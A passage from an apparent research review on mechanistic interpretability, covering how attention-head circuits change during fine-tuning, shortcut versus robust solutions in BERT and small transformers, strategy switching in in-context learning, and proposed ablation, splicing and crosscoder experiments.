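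In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, supervised fine-tuning added attention heads to the circuit, and most of them stayed until the end of training. About half of the added heads had appeared by step 100. With GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward fluctuated. The final set of new heads was small and overlapped little with the set from supervised fine-tuning. The smaller set fits the finding in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuit.

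Park and colleagues tested whether the distilled models needed their new heads by removing heads in groups of about five to ten. The table shows percentage accuracy on problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC.

| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| New after distillation | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
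| Only in the baseline circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| From a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0% to 26.6% is one problem. On AMC, removing the heads that belong only to the baseline circuit lowered the smaller model's score by 13.2 points, compared with 7.2 points for removing the new heads. The distilled model apparently still relied on heads that its own circuit leaves out, so distillation may have changed the model less than the difference between the circuits suggests. In the larger model, removing any of the three groups raised the AIME score. These ablations do not establish that the new heads are essential, or that they build on the old ones.

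Another problem is that each model's clean text opened in its own style ("Okay, so I have this problem" for the distilled model) and its corrupted text in the other model's style. Some heads may therefore seem new because they help produce a style of answer, whether or not they contribute to reasoning.

Park and colleagues also suspect that a model's initial skill affects where new attention heads appear. In Qwen2.5-Math, supervised fine-tuning added them mostly in the middle and later layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, which was weaker at arithmetic, they were spread over the early and middle layers. The two models also differed in architecture and pre-training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of skill.

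Qwen3-8B can reason at length or answer directly, depending on a setting in the prompt. It scores 80.0% on AIME 2024 when it reasons at length and 30.0% when it answers directly. Park and colleagues found that the circuits for the two modes largely overlap despite the gap in scores, and that the reasoning mode has no heads of its own. This shows that a model can switch between two very different behaviours without using a separate set of heads for each. Because the prompt selects the mode, the result does not show what happens when training replaces one solution with another.

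### A planted shortcut

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave their models a known shortcut. They pretrained small transformers on several tasks, including counting how often a given letter occurs in a string, and then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning strings, b occurred exactly once more than a, so a model that could already count a could get those strings right by adding one to its count of a.

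Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If f is the pretrained skill and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes

answer = g(f(x))

where f counts a and g adds one. This works only on strings with the planted relation between the two letters.

They varied how often the pre-training questions about counting asked for b. When 0.1% of the questions did, the fine-tuned models generally did well only on strings with the planted relation. These models learned to count b only at the higher of two learning rates, and only if some training strings broke the relation. At 10% or 30%, models learned to count b even if most of the fine-tuning strings had the relation, as long as some did not. This is the most direct evidence that a model's skill before fine-tuning matters, because the architecture and the fine-tuning task stayed the same. However, the evidence is about which solution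 a model learns, not how many of its connections change.

In models that had rarely counted b before fine-tuning, the old skill of counting a often survived beneath the wrapper. At the lower learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the models' ability to count a and lowered their accuracy on b. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, could still recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers.

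Jain and colleagues also retrained these models to count a. The models reached perfect accuracy after about 3,000 steps, while a control model that had originally learned to count b took 4,500. The advantage is modest, and the control reached perfect accuracy only at the higher learning rate.

A test with short stories showed a clearer difference early in retraining. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. With one method of removal, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, then rose to 56% after 30 steps of retraining. A control model that had not seen twists in pre-training also started at 12% but reached only 31% in 30 steps.

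In the counting task, the shortcut used the pretrained skill as a core, but the robust solution may not have. Jain and colleagues examined attention in a model whose initial weights came from a program written to count a. After fine-tuning, the model usually still attended to a. Its attention changed only when the learning rate was higher and the fine-tuning strings had no planted relation. Counting a did not help with those strings, so fine-tuning did not favour the shortcut. The experiment therefore does not show a single model moving from the shortcut to the robust solution.

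The number of a's is irrelevant to the right answer, as are the actors' names inserted into film reviews. Even if a model had to stop using the shortcut's core to count correctly, keeping its word matches could still help BERT.

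## Strategies that compete while sharing parts

A model can switch strategies and still reuse much of the same circuit. In the clearest example, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer that switched strategies while its second layer kept nearly the same function. The switch happened without any change in the training data, as in BERT's late rise.

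### Two labelled images and a query

Each training sequence contains two images, each followed by its label, and then a query image that the network must label. The images show handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, with 20 images per class. One of the two labelled images always belongs to the query's class, and every class keeps the same label throughout training.

The network can therefore find the right label in more than one way. With in-context learning, it finds the labelled image that resembles the query and copies its label. With in-weights learning, it gets the label from its weights without using the context. Singh and colleagues found almost no pure in-weights learning. When the right label was missing from the context, the network labelled only 0.08% of queries correctly, even after sixteen times the usual training.

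The strategy that eventually replaced in-context learning combines it with in-weights learning. The network recalls from its weights which label belongs to the query's class, but it can give that label only if it appears in the context. The strategy still works if the context pairs the label with the wrong image. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL).

Both strategies give the same answer on ordinary training sequences, so Singh and colleagues built tests to distinguish them. In the examples below, training always paired character X with label 24 and character Y with label 25, and the query is an X.

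| Test | Labelled images in the context | In-context learning | CIWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequence | X–24, Y–25 | 24 | 24 |
| New labels | X–0, Y–1 | 0 | guesses |
| Right label, no matching image | P–24, Q–31 | guesses | 24 |
| Flipped labels | X–25, Y–24 | 25 | 24 |

The flipped test measures which strategy dominates by the share of answers that follow the context, which is 100% for pure in-context learning and 0% for pure CIWL. This score rose early in training and later fell to zero. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network could use both strategies, and the balance gradually moved towards CIWL. By the end of training, the network got 98.7% right when the context held the right label but no matching image. Guessing between the two labels would give 50%.

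### The first layer changes its job

The transformer has eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. In-context learning uses a standard induction circuit. In the first layer, each label attends to its image, the token before it, and picks up information about that image. In the second layer, the query attends to the label of the image it resembles and copies that label into the answer.

In CIWL, each label attends to itself in the first layer. Singh and colleagues believe that the layer then converts the label into a typical representation of its class, although they could not verify this directly. The second layer again finds the label that matches the query and copies it, but CIWL matches the query against the class that the label stood for in training, while the other strategy matches it against the image beside the label.

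Ablations of the finished network confirm that the second layer relies on the first. Removing the first layer's direct contribution to the answer lowered accuracy only from 98.7% to 98.5%. Removing its contribution to the second layer's keys, which help determine where heads attend, lowered accuracy to 57.5%. Removing its contribution to the values, the information that heads copy, lowered accuracy to 59.3%. A one-layer transformer trained on the same data also learned CIWL, so CIWL doesn't need two layers.

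### Splicing checkpoints

To find out which layer caused the switch, Singh and colleagues combined weights from different points in the same training run:

answer = layer 2 from time t₂ (layer 1 from time t₁ (input))

The embeddings came with layer 1, and the output weights came with layer 2.

One experiment combined layer 2 from the end of training with layer 1 from each earlier checkpoint. Except during the flat stretch at the start of training, the spliced networks behaved much like the original network at time t₁. Second-layer weights from a network that used CIWL could therefore carry out in-context learning when given input from an earlier first layer.

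In the other experiment, they fixed layer 1 at a chosen checkpoint and took layer 2 from later ones. The scores on all the tests barely changed after that checkpoint, so fixing layer 1 also kept the strategy from changing. Together, the experiments show that later changes in layer 2 were neither necessary nor sufficient for the switch.

Splicing tests whether shared components still do the same job, which containment cannot show. It can also follow a change within one training run, unlike the stitching of separately trained BERT models. But splicing whole layers doesn't show what each head contributes, and layer 2 may have changed in ways these tests did not detect.

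Three first-layer heads were crucial for in-context learning in the main run. If the eight second-layer heads belong to both circuits, the earlier circuit has 11 heads and shares at least 8 of them (73%) with the later one, which is high containment. Yet the network's answers to flipped labels reversed completely. Overlap alone therefore does not rule out switching, including in BERT, whose subnetworks also share heads.

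The case doesn't fit the core-then-extend account either. Singh and colleagues trained another network whose first-layer heads couldn't attend to the previous token. In-context learning never appeared, but CIWL developed at about the same pace as before. CIWL, the later strategy, shares parts with in-context learning but doesn't need in-context learning to develop first.

### How the slower strategy helps the faster one

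Why in-context learning appears at all is a puzzle if training eventually replaces it. Park et al. (2025), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, attribute its temporary appearance to competition between algorithms. Singh and colleagues argue that competition explains why in-context learning disappears, but that cooperation is needed to explain why it emerges.

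They first trained a network on sequences with labels randomly reassigned in each one, so that only in-context learning could work. Learning stalled for a long time, although in-context learning had emerged quickly on the ordinary data. The network learned quickly once they gave it the second-layer and output weights from the end of a run on the ordinary data and kept those weights fixed.

Those weights might have been useful only because the ordinary run had gone through a period of in-context learning. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained another network on data that CIWL could solve but in-context learning could not. Its second-layer and output weights also made in-context learning possible, but only if they were taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. Earlier weights did not help, presumably because the layer had not yet learned to match and copy. Later weights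 did not help either, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the layer had become too specialised in CIWL.

Singh and colleagues also took checkpoints from this CIWL-only run and continued training on the ordinary data. In-context learning appeared briefly when they started from early checkpoints, but never when they started from late ones. So CIWL helps in-context learning emerge while CIWL is still developing, but blocks it once CIWL is fully formed. They call this "strategy coopetition", borrowing a game theory term for rivals that also cooperate. The strategies cooperate by sharing the second layer and compete over what the first layer does.

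These experiments are good evidence that a second layer trained for CIWL can support in-context learning, but less direct evidence of what happens in an ordinary run, where both strategies train that layer at once. In-context learning did not emerge in these small networks with other common ways of encoding token positions, or with only 1,600 classes of five images each.

In-context learning didn't depend on particular first-layer heads, however. When Singh and colleagues disabled the three crucial heads from the start, it emerged only slightly later, so other heads must have taken over their role.

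### A mathematical model with four vectors

Singh and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning in a model that learns four vectors, **a**, **b**, **c** and **d**, by gradient descent. Each has a target value, marked with a star. The errors of the two strategies are

M₁ = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖²  (in-context learning)

M₂ = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖²  (CIWL)

and the model minimises

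loss = (M₁ + μ₁) × M₂ + α‖a⊗d‖²

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the others. The product is zero if any of its vectors is zero, so a strategy works only when all its parts are present. Vector **a** represents the first layer's attention to the previous token, and **d** represents its attention to the same token. Both strategies use **b** and **c**, which represent the second layer.

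The two errors are multiplied because either strategy can solve the training task. The constant μ₁ gives in-context learning a small disadvantage by leaving some loss even when M₁ is zero. The last term represents competition for the first layer, with strength α, and disappears only if **a** or **d** is zero. Singh and colleagues set both constants to 0.1. They gave **d** 160 numbers and the other vectors 20 each, which makes CIWL slower to learn.

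The table shows the loss in four idealised states, scaled so that every complete product has a squared size of 1.

| What the model has learned | M₁ | M₂ | Competition term | Loss with μ₁ = 0.1 | Loss with μ₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all vectors zero) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| In-context learning only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| CIWL only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

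In-context learning develops first and removes most of the loss. Only CIWL brings the loss to zero by itself, so **d** keeps growing, and the competition term then pushes **a** back to zero.

The gradient shows that the strategies can help and hinder each other at the same time. Both errors train **b** and **c**, so progress on either strategy can improve the shared parts. But the gradient of M₂ is multiplied by M₁ + μ₁, which falls from 1.1 to 0.1 as in-context learning develops. By then, the parts CIWL shares already work, but its signal for learning **d** is much weaker.

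In the model, CIWL also became slightly worse for a short time just as in-context learning was nearly complete. Singh and colleagues had not noticed this in the transformer, but when they re-examined its loss, they found a similar dip in performance, which they do not fully understand. The model is not evidence that the strategies share parts, because its equations assume that they do.

Its prediction for μ₁ = 0 is a better test. In-context learning, the faster strategy, has no disadvantage in that case, so it should remain. To remove the disadvantage in the transformer, Singh and colleagues made the matching image in the context identical to the query, instead of another drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted, both in that transformer and in a 12-layer one with MLP layers, although in the 12-layer model it had not completely faded by the end of training on the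 ordinary data either.

### How this differs from BERT's late rise

Singh and colleagues' network has 16 attention heads, starts from random weights and learns one artificial task. With so few heads, strategies may have to share parts that could stay separate in a larger model. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports that a model with one attention head went through distinct phases as its circuit changed. In a model with two heads, each head specialised in a different circuit, and accuracy rose more smoothly. BERT has nine times as many heads as Singh and colleagues' network, so its strategies may have less need to share them.

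Both strategies are right on every ordinary sequence, and the flipped test measures a preference between them. The switch is therefore not from a shortcut to a robust solution. If anything, it is towards the less robust strategy, because of the two, only in-context learning can handle new labels. The sequences with images also contain no counterexamples to in-context learning, unlike MNLI with its minority examples.

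*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) comes closer to the contrast in HANS. A transformer can learn to output the token at a certain position, which works on the training data but fails on sequences of unfamiliar length or structure. Or it can learn an induction circuit, which finds the relevant token wherever it occurs. The study examines how the training data determine which of these a model learns, but does not trace how a model might turn one into the other.

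The location of the shared layers also differs. In the transformer, the second layer stays the same and the first changes, whereas the BERT results suggest that the early layers are shared and the late ones differ.

### Sharing the first layer

A different task produces an arrangement more like BERT's. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences generated by Markov chains, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The network can generalise by checking what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. It can also memorise the training chains, identify which one produced the sequence, and recall that chain's probabilities.

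With an intermediate number of training chains, between about 94 and an estimated 7,000, the network first generalised and later switched to memorising. In both phases, the first layer attended mainly to the previous state. In the generalising phase, the second layer matched the current state to its earlier occurrences. In the memorising phase, the second layer averaged information from the whole sequence, and an MLP layer used that average to predict the next state.

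Gibson and colleagues based this description on attention patterns and ablating connections between parts of the network. They did not splice checkpoints, so it is unclear whether the first layers from the two phases are interchangeable. The network again shifts from a more general strategy to one that relies on memory.

They also showed that the speed of learning affects which strategy comes first. When they slowed the learning of previous-state attention, the network needed about twice as many chains to generalise. When they sped up memorisation by giving a later layer the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence, the network needed ten times as many.

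### When shared parts help

Whether two circuits help or hinder each other can depend on which parts they share. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies three-layer transformers with one head per layer. An induction circuit needs heads in two different layers, so three circuits are possible. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 cooperate because they use the first layer in the same way. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both because it needs the same layers for different jobs. All three circuits carry out the same strategy, so this is evidence about circuits sharing parts, not about a change in behaviour.

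Musat and colleagues also derived how a memorised solution slows in-context learning in a two-layer model. Let f_r be the share of queries about rare tokens, which the network cannot memorise, and f_v the share of the remaining queries whose answer in the context differs from the memorised one. Once memorisation works, the gradient for in-context learning is multiplied by approximately

f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

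If both shares are 10%, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so in-context learning receives less than a fifth of its former gradient. The result holds for an idealised model with a large vocabulary. It could explain why a robust solution might develop slowly in BERT, where only a few training examples penalise the shortcut.

### Changing roles in language models

Components can also change their roles in larger models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They took the top 2% of heads of each kind in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two sets shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

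Comparing induction heads and function-vector heads only at the end of training would miss much of the reuse between them. In the seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through pre-training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

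They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the later mechanism, but have not tested this by removing induction heads during training. Another possibility is that the heads acquired several functions, which would lower their induction scores even if they still performed induction.

Models can also keep a function while replacing the heads that perform it, as Tigges and colleagues found for completing sentences with a name. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports the same for induction in three models with about one billion parameters. Induction appeared early in pre-training and remained, but some of the initially dominant heads later lost the induction pattern, and others took over.

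## Experiments that would separate the accounts

Finding the same heads before and after BERT's late rise would not show which account is right, because Singh and colleagues' image-labelling network kept its second layer while it changed strategies. A better test is to change the shared heads, or what other components receive from them, and measure the effect on robust answers. Nobody seems to have published any of the five experiments below for a fine-tuned model with a known shortcut, but researchers have run closely similar experiments for most of them.

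The experiments start from the BERT model that Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI. They compare the last checkpoint before accuracy on HANS rises, which comes early in training, with the final checkpoint. Bhaskar and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps of the 61,360-step run, often enough to find the start of the rise. The nine shared heads seem to have different roles, so it makes sense to test the lower heads that robust answers depend on (2.5, 3.7 and 4.0) separately from the upper heads that work against some robust answers (8.11 and 10.10).

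The experiments should use balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on pairs that break the shortcut and its accuracy on pairs that obey it. A model that never answers "entailment" gets every shortcut-breaking pair right, but any model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

### Pruning for robust answers without the shared heads

Bhaskar and colleagues' search had no reason to keep components that matter only on HANS. A search for robust subnetworks would use the correct labels of an equal mix of MNLI and HANS pairs, keep the final model's weights fixed, and minimise

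loss = cross-entropy + size penalty + γ Σ zₕ

where the sum runs over the nine shared heads and zₕ is the mask value of head h. Raising γ makes the shared heads more expensive to keep, until the search drops them all. On the core-then-extend account, balanced accuracy should fall as they disappear. On the switching account, the search should find a subnetwork without them that is as robust as the best one it finds at γ = 0.

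The existing ablations don't rule out a separate robust solution. Removing the three lower heads from the full model leaves every other component that pushes it towards "entailment", and these could outweigh such a solution. The new search could remove them.

The main confound is that a mask trained on HANS may construct a robust solution instead of finding one. Testing on pairs with new words and templates would help, as would running the same search on the early checkpoint. If the early search also succeeds, the subnetwork is not evidence of what changed during the late rise. A failed search is informative only if the search at γ = 0 succeeds and a similar penalty on nine control heads does little harm. The experimenter should also check whether a successful subnetwork contains other heads that match repeated words. If it does, robust answers don't need these nine heads but may still need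 word matches.

### Removing or freezing the shared heads before the late rise

An experimenter could take the early checkpoint, fix the outputs of the lower shared heads at their averages, and continue fine-tuning on MNLI. If the robust solution builds on these heads, accuracy on HANS should rise much less or much later than usual. If a separate solution takes over, accuracy should rise as usual.

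Freezing the heads tests whether the robust solution needs them to change. To do this, the experimenter can run a copy of the early checkpoint on the same examples and insert its outputs for these heads into the model during training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) call this kind of intervention clamping and developed software for it in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* Freezing only the heads' weights would not hold their function constant, because their inputs change as the layers below them learn. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues also found that fixing weights was not enough.

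Their results show why removing heads may only delay learning. In a two-layer transformer with eight heads in its second layer, they disabled all but one of those heads throughout training. Whichever head they left active, the network learned the task almost perfectly, though later than usual. BERT also has spare heads, so when accuracy rises matters as much as its final level.

The closest precedent in a model like BERT is a pre-training study, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), of attention heads that follow grammatical relations between words. Models did not develop their usual grammatical abilities when training suppressed this kind of attention, but brief suppression improved the model. An experiment on BERT could also briefly remove the shared heads and then restore them. This might help a competing solution develop, whereas a solution built on the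 heads could not develop until they were restored.

The control heads need to be as important for ordinary MNLI pairs at the early checkpoint as the heads being tested. Otherwise, removing the tested heads might just slow learning in general. The two sets need to be matched as groups, because removing heads together can have a larger effect than their separate removals suggest. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), the drops in in-domain accuracy from removing four heads individually added up to 37 points, but removing all four together lowered it by 69, from 84.3% to 15.1%. Removing a control group of the same size barely changed in-domain accuracy but raised out-of-domain accuracy from 22.1% to 34.0%. The experiment therefore needs several control groups, because a single one can mislead.

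The upper shared heads make a useful control in BERT because MNLI accuracy depends on them at least as much as on the lower ones. Other groups may need more than three heads to match that effect, since removing a single head outside the nine barely changes MNLI accuracy on average. The experimenter should choose all groups on one set of examples and measure their effects on another. Even that may not show that a head is specific to a task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports five heads whose effects on held-out data exceeded those of random and same-layer controls but were not reliably specific. It also warns against zeroing part of the attention layer's final output, a coding error that removes a bit of every head's contribution instead of removing one head's contribution.

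The table gives two invented sets of results. Each figure is an average over ten runs from the same early checkpoint, which has a balanced accuracy of 51%.

| Treatment from the early checkpoint onwards | Final MNLI accuracy | Balanced HANS accuracy, outcome A | Balanced HANS accuracy, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 77% | 77% |
| Freeze lower shared heads | 83% | 75% | 76% |
| Remove lower shared heads | 82% | 55% | 75% |
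| Freeze control heads | 83% | 76% | 77% |
| Remove control heads | 82% | 74% | 74% |

The core-then-extend account predicts outcome A, in which the model hardly generalises without the lower heads, and their early function is good enough for the robust solution. The switching account could explain this result only if the heads helped the model to learn the robust solution without being part of it. Removing the heads from the finished, untreated model would test this, and doing so is already known to lower BERT's accuracy sharply. Outcome A would still allow a partial switch, in which new upper layers replace old ones but use the same word matches.

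The switching account predicts outcome B. A defender of the core-then-extend account could reply that other heads took over the word matching. If they did, the rise should come later than in untreated runs, new heads should attend to repeated words, and removing those heads as well should prevent the rise. If none of this happens, the robust solution doesn't need the core.

A third possibility is that freezing the lower heads holds accuracy at 55% while MNLI accuracy stays at 83%. The model would then need to change what these heads compute, as Chou and Hoang's small transformers seem to have done.

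Differences of two or three points in the table mean little. Among the models in Juneja and colleagues' larger cluster, accuracy on shortcut-breaking pairs had a standard deviation of 11 points. If it varies as much here and accuracy on the other pairs barely varies, balanced accuracy has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. The difference between two averages of ten runs then has a standard error of

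5.5 × √(2/10) ≈ 2.5 points

The experiment would need only modest compute. Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for five epochs in about 3 hours on one graphics card, so 50 runs of that length would take about 150 hours, compared with roughly 750 for their whole project. Following the rise to epoch 10 would double the experiment's computing time.

### Putting early heads into the final model

Splicing can test more directly whether a head's early function is enough. The experimenter replaces the weights of the lower shared heads in the final model with those from the early checkpoint and leaves the rest unchanged. Robust accuracy could survive because the early heads do what the final model needs, or because it doesn't need them at all. The result therefore has to be compared with removal:

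share restored = (accuracy with early heads − accuracy without heads) / (final accuracy − accuracy without heads)

The final model scores 86.7% on swaps, but only 3.6% without the three heads. If replacing those heads with their early versions brought the score to 78.4%, the early versions would restore 90% of the loss. The strong form of the core-then-extend account, in which the core keeps its function, predicts that they would restore nearly all of it. If they restored almost none, that would mean the heads' function had changed. The switching account predicts that removing the heads causes little loss, so the existing ablations already count against its strict form.

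Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, ran the reverse experiment on pre-training checkpoints, moving a head from a late checkpoint into an early one. When completing a sentence with a name, Pythia models prefer the repeated name to the right one early in training, and the 160-million-parameter model chooses correctly between the two only 31.7% of the time. Later in training, one head strongly lowers the repeated name's score. Giving the early model that head's final weights raised its accuracy to 68.7% and closed 35% of the gap between the early and final models' margins in favour of the right name. The same change closed 68% of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the one-billion-parameter model.

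Their controls would also suit BERT. Moving eight other heads at once closed at most 11% of the gap, so the improvement isn't a general effect of using late weights. Multiplying the early head's output by sixteen raised accuracy in the smallest model to only 36.3%, so the head had learned a different computation, not just a larger output.

For BERT, the largest risk is that the splice succeeds trivially. If fine-tuning barely changed the heads' weights after the early checkpoint, restoring the early weights will barely change the model. Random weight changes of the same size would provide a baseline. The splice could also fail only because the early heads don't fit the final model's altered layers. Splicing in early versions of control heads would show how much harm this mismatch does.

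Copying a head's weights differs from copying its outputs, because a spliced head has to compute its output afresh from the inputs it receives in the final model. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that inserting a specialised model's activations into its base model shows where information begins to affect behaviour, which may be later than where it arises. A useful comparison would be to splice in heads from a model that never had the shortcut. *Deneb-Vritra* includes such a comparison in its grafting experiment, using a version of the model fine-tuned on randomised names. The equivalent for BERT is a model fine-tuned on pairs in which word overlap does not predict the label.

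### Following word matches into later heads

Path patching can test whether the added heads use the core's output, as the core-then-extend account requires. The experimenter would change only what head 4.0 sends to the added heads, which are the heads that robust subnetworks keep and shortcut subnetworks drop. The core-then-extend account predicts that this lowers robust accuracy, while the switching account predicts that it does not. Under the switching account, changing what head 4.0 sends to other heads may still affect the shortcut.

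A more specific version pairs the premise "The doctor advised the president" with two hypotheses, one that repeats it and one that swaps its nouns. If later heads use word matches to compare the order of the nouns, giving them the matches from the unswapped pair should make the model accept the swapped one. Dahiya and Blondin ran a similar test with names. When they changed the name that a group of early copying heads read, the heads' contribution moved towards the new name. Such a shift is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, which almost any disruption can cause. In the 160-million-parameter model, substituting random activations at the second mention of the repeated name had nearly the same effect as substituting activations from a matched sentence.

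One component can depend on another without a direct connection between them. Dahiya and Blondin found that the late head that lowers the repeated name's score depends on the network's first MLP layer. Changing that layer's output reduced the head's attention to the repeated name from 93% to 68% in the smallest model. The direct path carried none of this effect, so the information must have passed through other components. In BERT, too, the test has to include paths through intermediate heads and MLP layers. It should also separate the inputs that determine where a head attends from the information the head copies.

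Backup heads are a further confound. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests for them by holding suspected backups at the outputs they had before the ablation, so that they cannot respond to it. Holding the known backup heads in place lowered the model's margin for the right name by 0.57, but holding groups picked by two other selection methods lowered it by 1.36 and 1.97. A large drop therefore shows that the model relies on a group, but not that the group is the backup.

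### Runs that generalise and runs that never do

Any of these results could be specific to one model. The fifth experiment would fine-tune BERT with, say, 20 seeds for 20 epochs and repeat the other tests in each run. McCoy, Min and Linzen's models already differed widely on swaps after three epochs, so some runs may well never generalise.

On the core-then-extend account, every run should form a core, but only the runs that generalise should add heads that use it. Damaging the core should reduce robust behaviour in all the runs that generalise. On the switching account, the runs that generalise should come to rely on a different set of components, while the others keep relying on the components that implement the shortcut. Differences in the models' overall quality could produce a similar contrast between the two groups, so the experiment should compare runs with similar accuracy on MNLI.

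The search for shared heads has to be repeated for each run, since Prasanna and colleagues found that different runs keep different ones. The order of events may be more consistent than the heads. In two separately trained GPT-2 models, Dahiya and Blondin found that different heads came to lower the repeated name's score, but both models were sensitive to repetition before those heads mattered. They also found that nine Pythia models, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights, all went through the early stage of preferring the repeated name.

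Runs may also have different numbers of heads with a given role, which makes their ablations hard to compare. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) deals with this by making attention uniform in every head of every model, and then checks the result one head at a time. With both methods, ablating heads that detect violations of a nested structure made models follow the nested rule less often on out-of-domain data, while ablating "sign-matching" heads made them follow it more often. Making all of BERT's attention uniform would probably destroy too much, but ablating the same number of heads in each run would be a reasonable substitute.

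A run that never generalises has almost no robust accuracy to lose. The experimenter should therefore measure how much more strongly the model favours "entailment" on pairs where that label is correct than on similar pairs where it is wrong. This difference can change even when the model's answers do not.

### Models with a known answer

Each of these tests is convincing only once it has given the right result on models whose structure is known. Two such models could be built from BERT by dividing its attention heads and MLP neurons into two halves, A and B. In both models, half A would learn to give the shortcut's answers.

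For the model with separate solutions, B learns the robust task from the sentences alone, with no access to A. The answer combines their scores:

scores = (1 − c) × scores from A + c × scores from B

Raising c from 0 to 1 over a series of artificial checkpoints produces a late rise by switching. For the nested model, A stays fixed and B reads A's internal vectors instead of the sentences. B learns a correction, and

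scores = scores from A + c × correction from B

so raising c produces a late rise by extension. The experimenter can adjust the two models until their accuracy curves are nearly the same.

Bhaskar and colleagues' original pruning method should be tested first. If it finds many shared heads in the separate model at c = 0.5, the nine heads in BERT are weak evidence of a core. The removal experiment should prevent robust answers in the nested model but not in the separate one. Repeating the test with 20 versions of each model would give an error rate for every method.

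Tracr, a tool that Singh and colleagues mention in their induction-head study, offers even more certainty because it turns certain programs into transformer weights, which means every step of the computation is known. But these networks lack the redundancy of trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on BERT. The image-labelling network, whose code is public, could serve as a control for the intermediate case, in which a model switches between strategies that share parts.

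### What a current decoder model needs

BERT is convenient, but it is much smaller than the decoder models now in use, which generate text one token at a time. A test in such a model needs a measurable shortcut. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a planted signal that agrees with the right answer during training but no longer does at test time. It reports accuracy alongside the shortcut rate, the share of test examples on which the model gives the answer that the signal indicates. With accuracy alone, it would be hard to tell a model that follows the signal from one that makes errors for other reasons. The training data would also need a few counterexamples, as in MNLI, to produce a late rise.

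The experiments also need closely spaced checkpoints. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used Olmo-3-7B because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Three checkpoints are enough to compare stages but too few to follow a transition. In Dahiya and Blondin's smallest model, the late head's attention to the repeated name rose from 0.9% to 84.9% between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Researchers would probably have to fine-tune a model themselves and save it about every 50 steps around the rise.

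Dalton's results also give a reason to be cautious about inferring how a model works from what can be read in its activations. He studied addition and found that simple classifiers could read the carried digits from the model's activations about equally well after the first and last stages. But when he patched activations to change a carry in 64 problems, the model never gave the complete answer that the change implied. The model may not use the carry information in the way he assumed, or he may have patched the wrong place.

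When Dalton gave each checkpoint reasoning written by the others, accuracy depended mainly on which checkpoint had written the reasoning, so part of a robust solution may lie in the text a model writes. Experiments can avoid this complication by asking for an immediate answer, but they then leave out much of what current models do.

Attention heads are also too coarse a unit, since Li and Subramani's circuits were far more specific to a task when they were made up of individual neurons. Features, which are directions in a model's activations that represent particular patterns in the text, may be better still.

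### Tracking features across checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder finds features by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Separate autoencoders for two checkpoints produce two dictionaries that are hard to compare. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints. If x_c is the activation vector at checkpoint c for a given token, the feature strengths f and the reconstructed vectors are

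f = ReLU(Σ E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

where the sum runs over the checkpoints. Each checkpoint has its own matrices E_c and D_c, but they share f. Training makes the reconstructions accurate while keeping few features active.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied this to three language models with about one billion parameters during pre-training. They estimated how much removing each feature would reduce a model's preference for the correct verb form, then divided the size of that effect at one checkpoint by the total over all three checkpoints. The table gives these shares for some features in Pythia.

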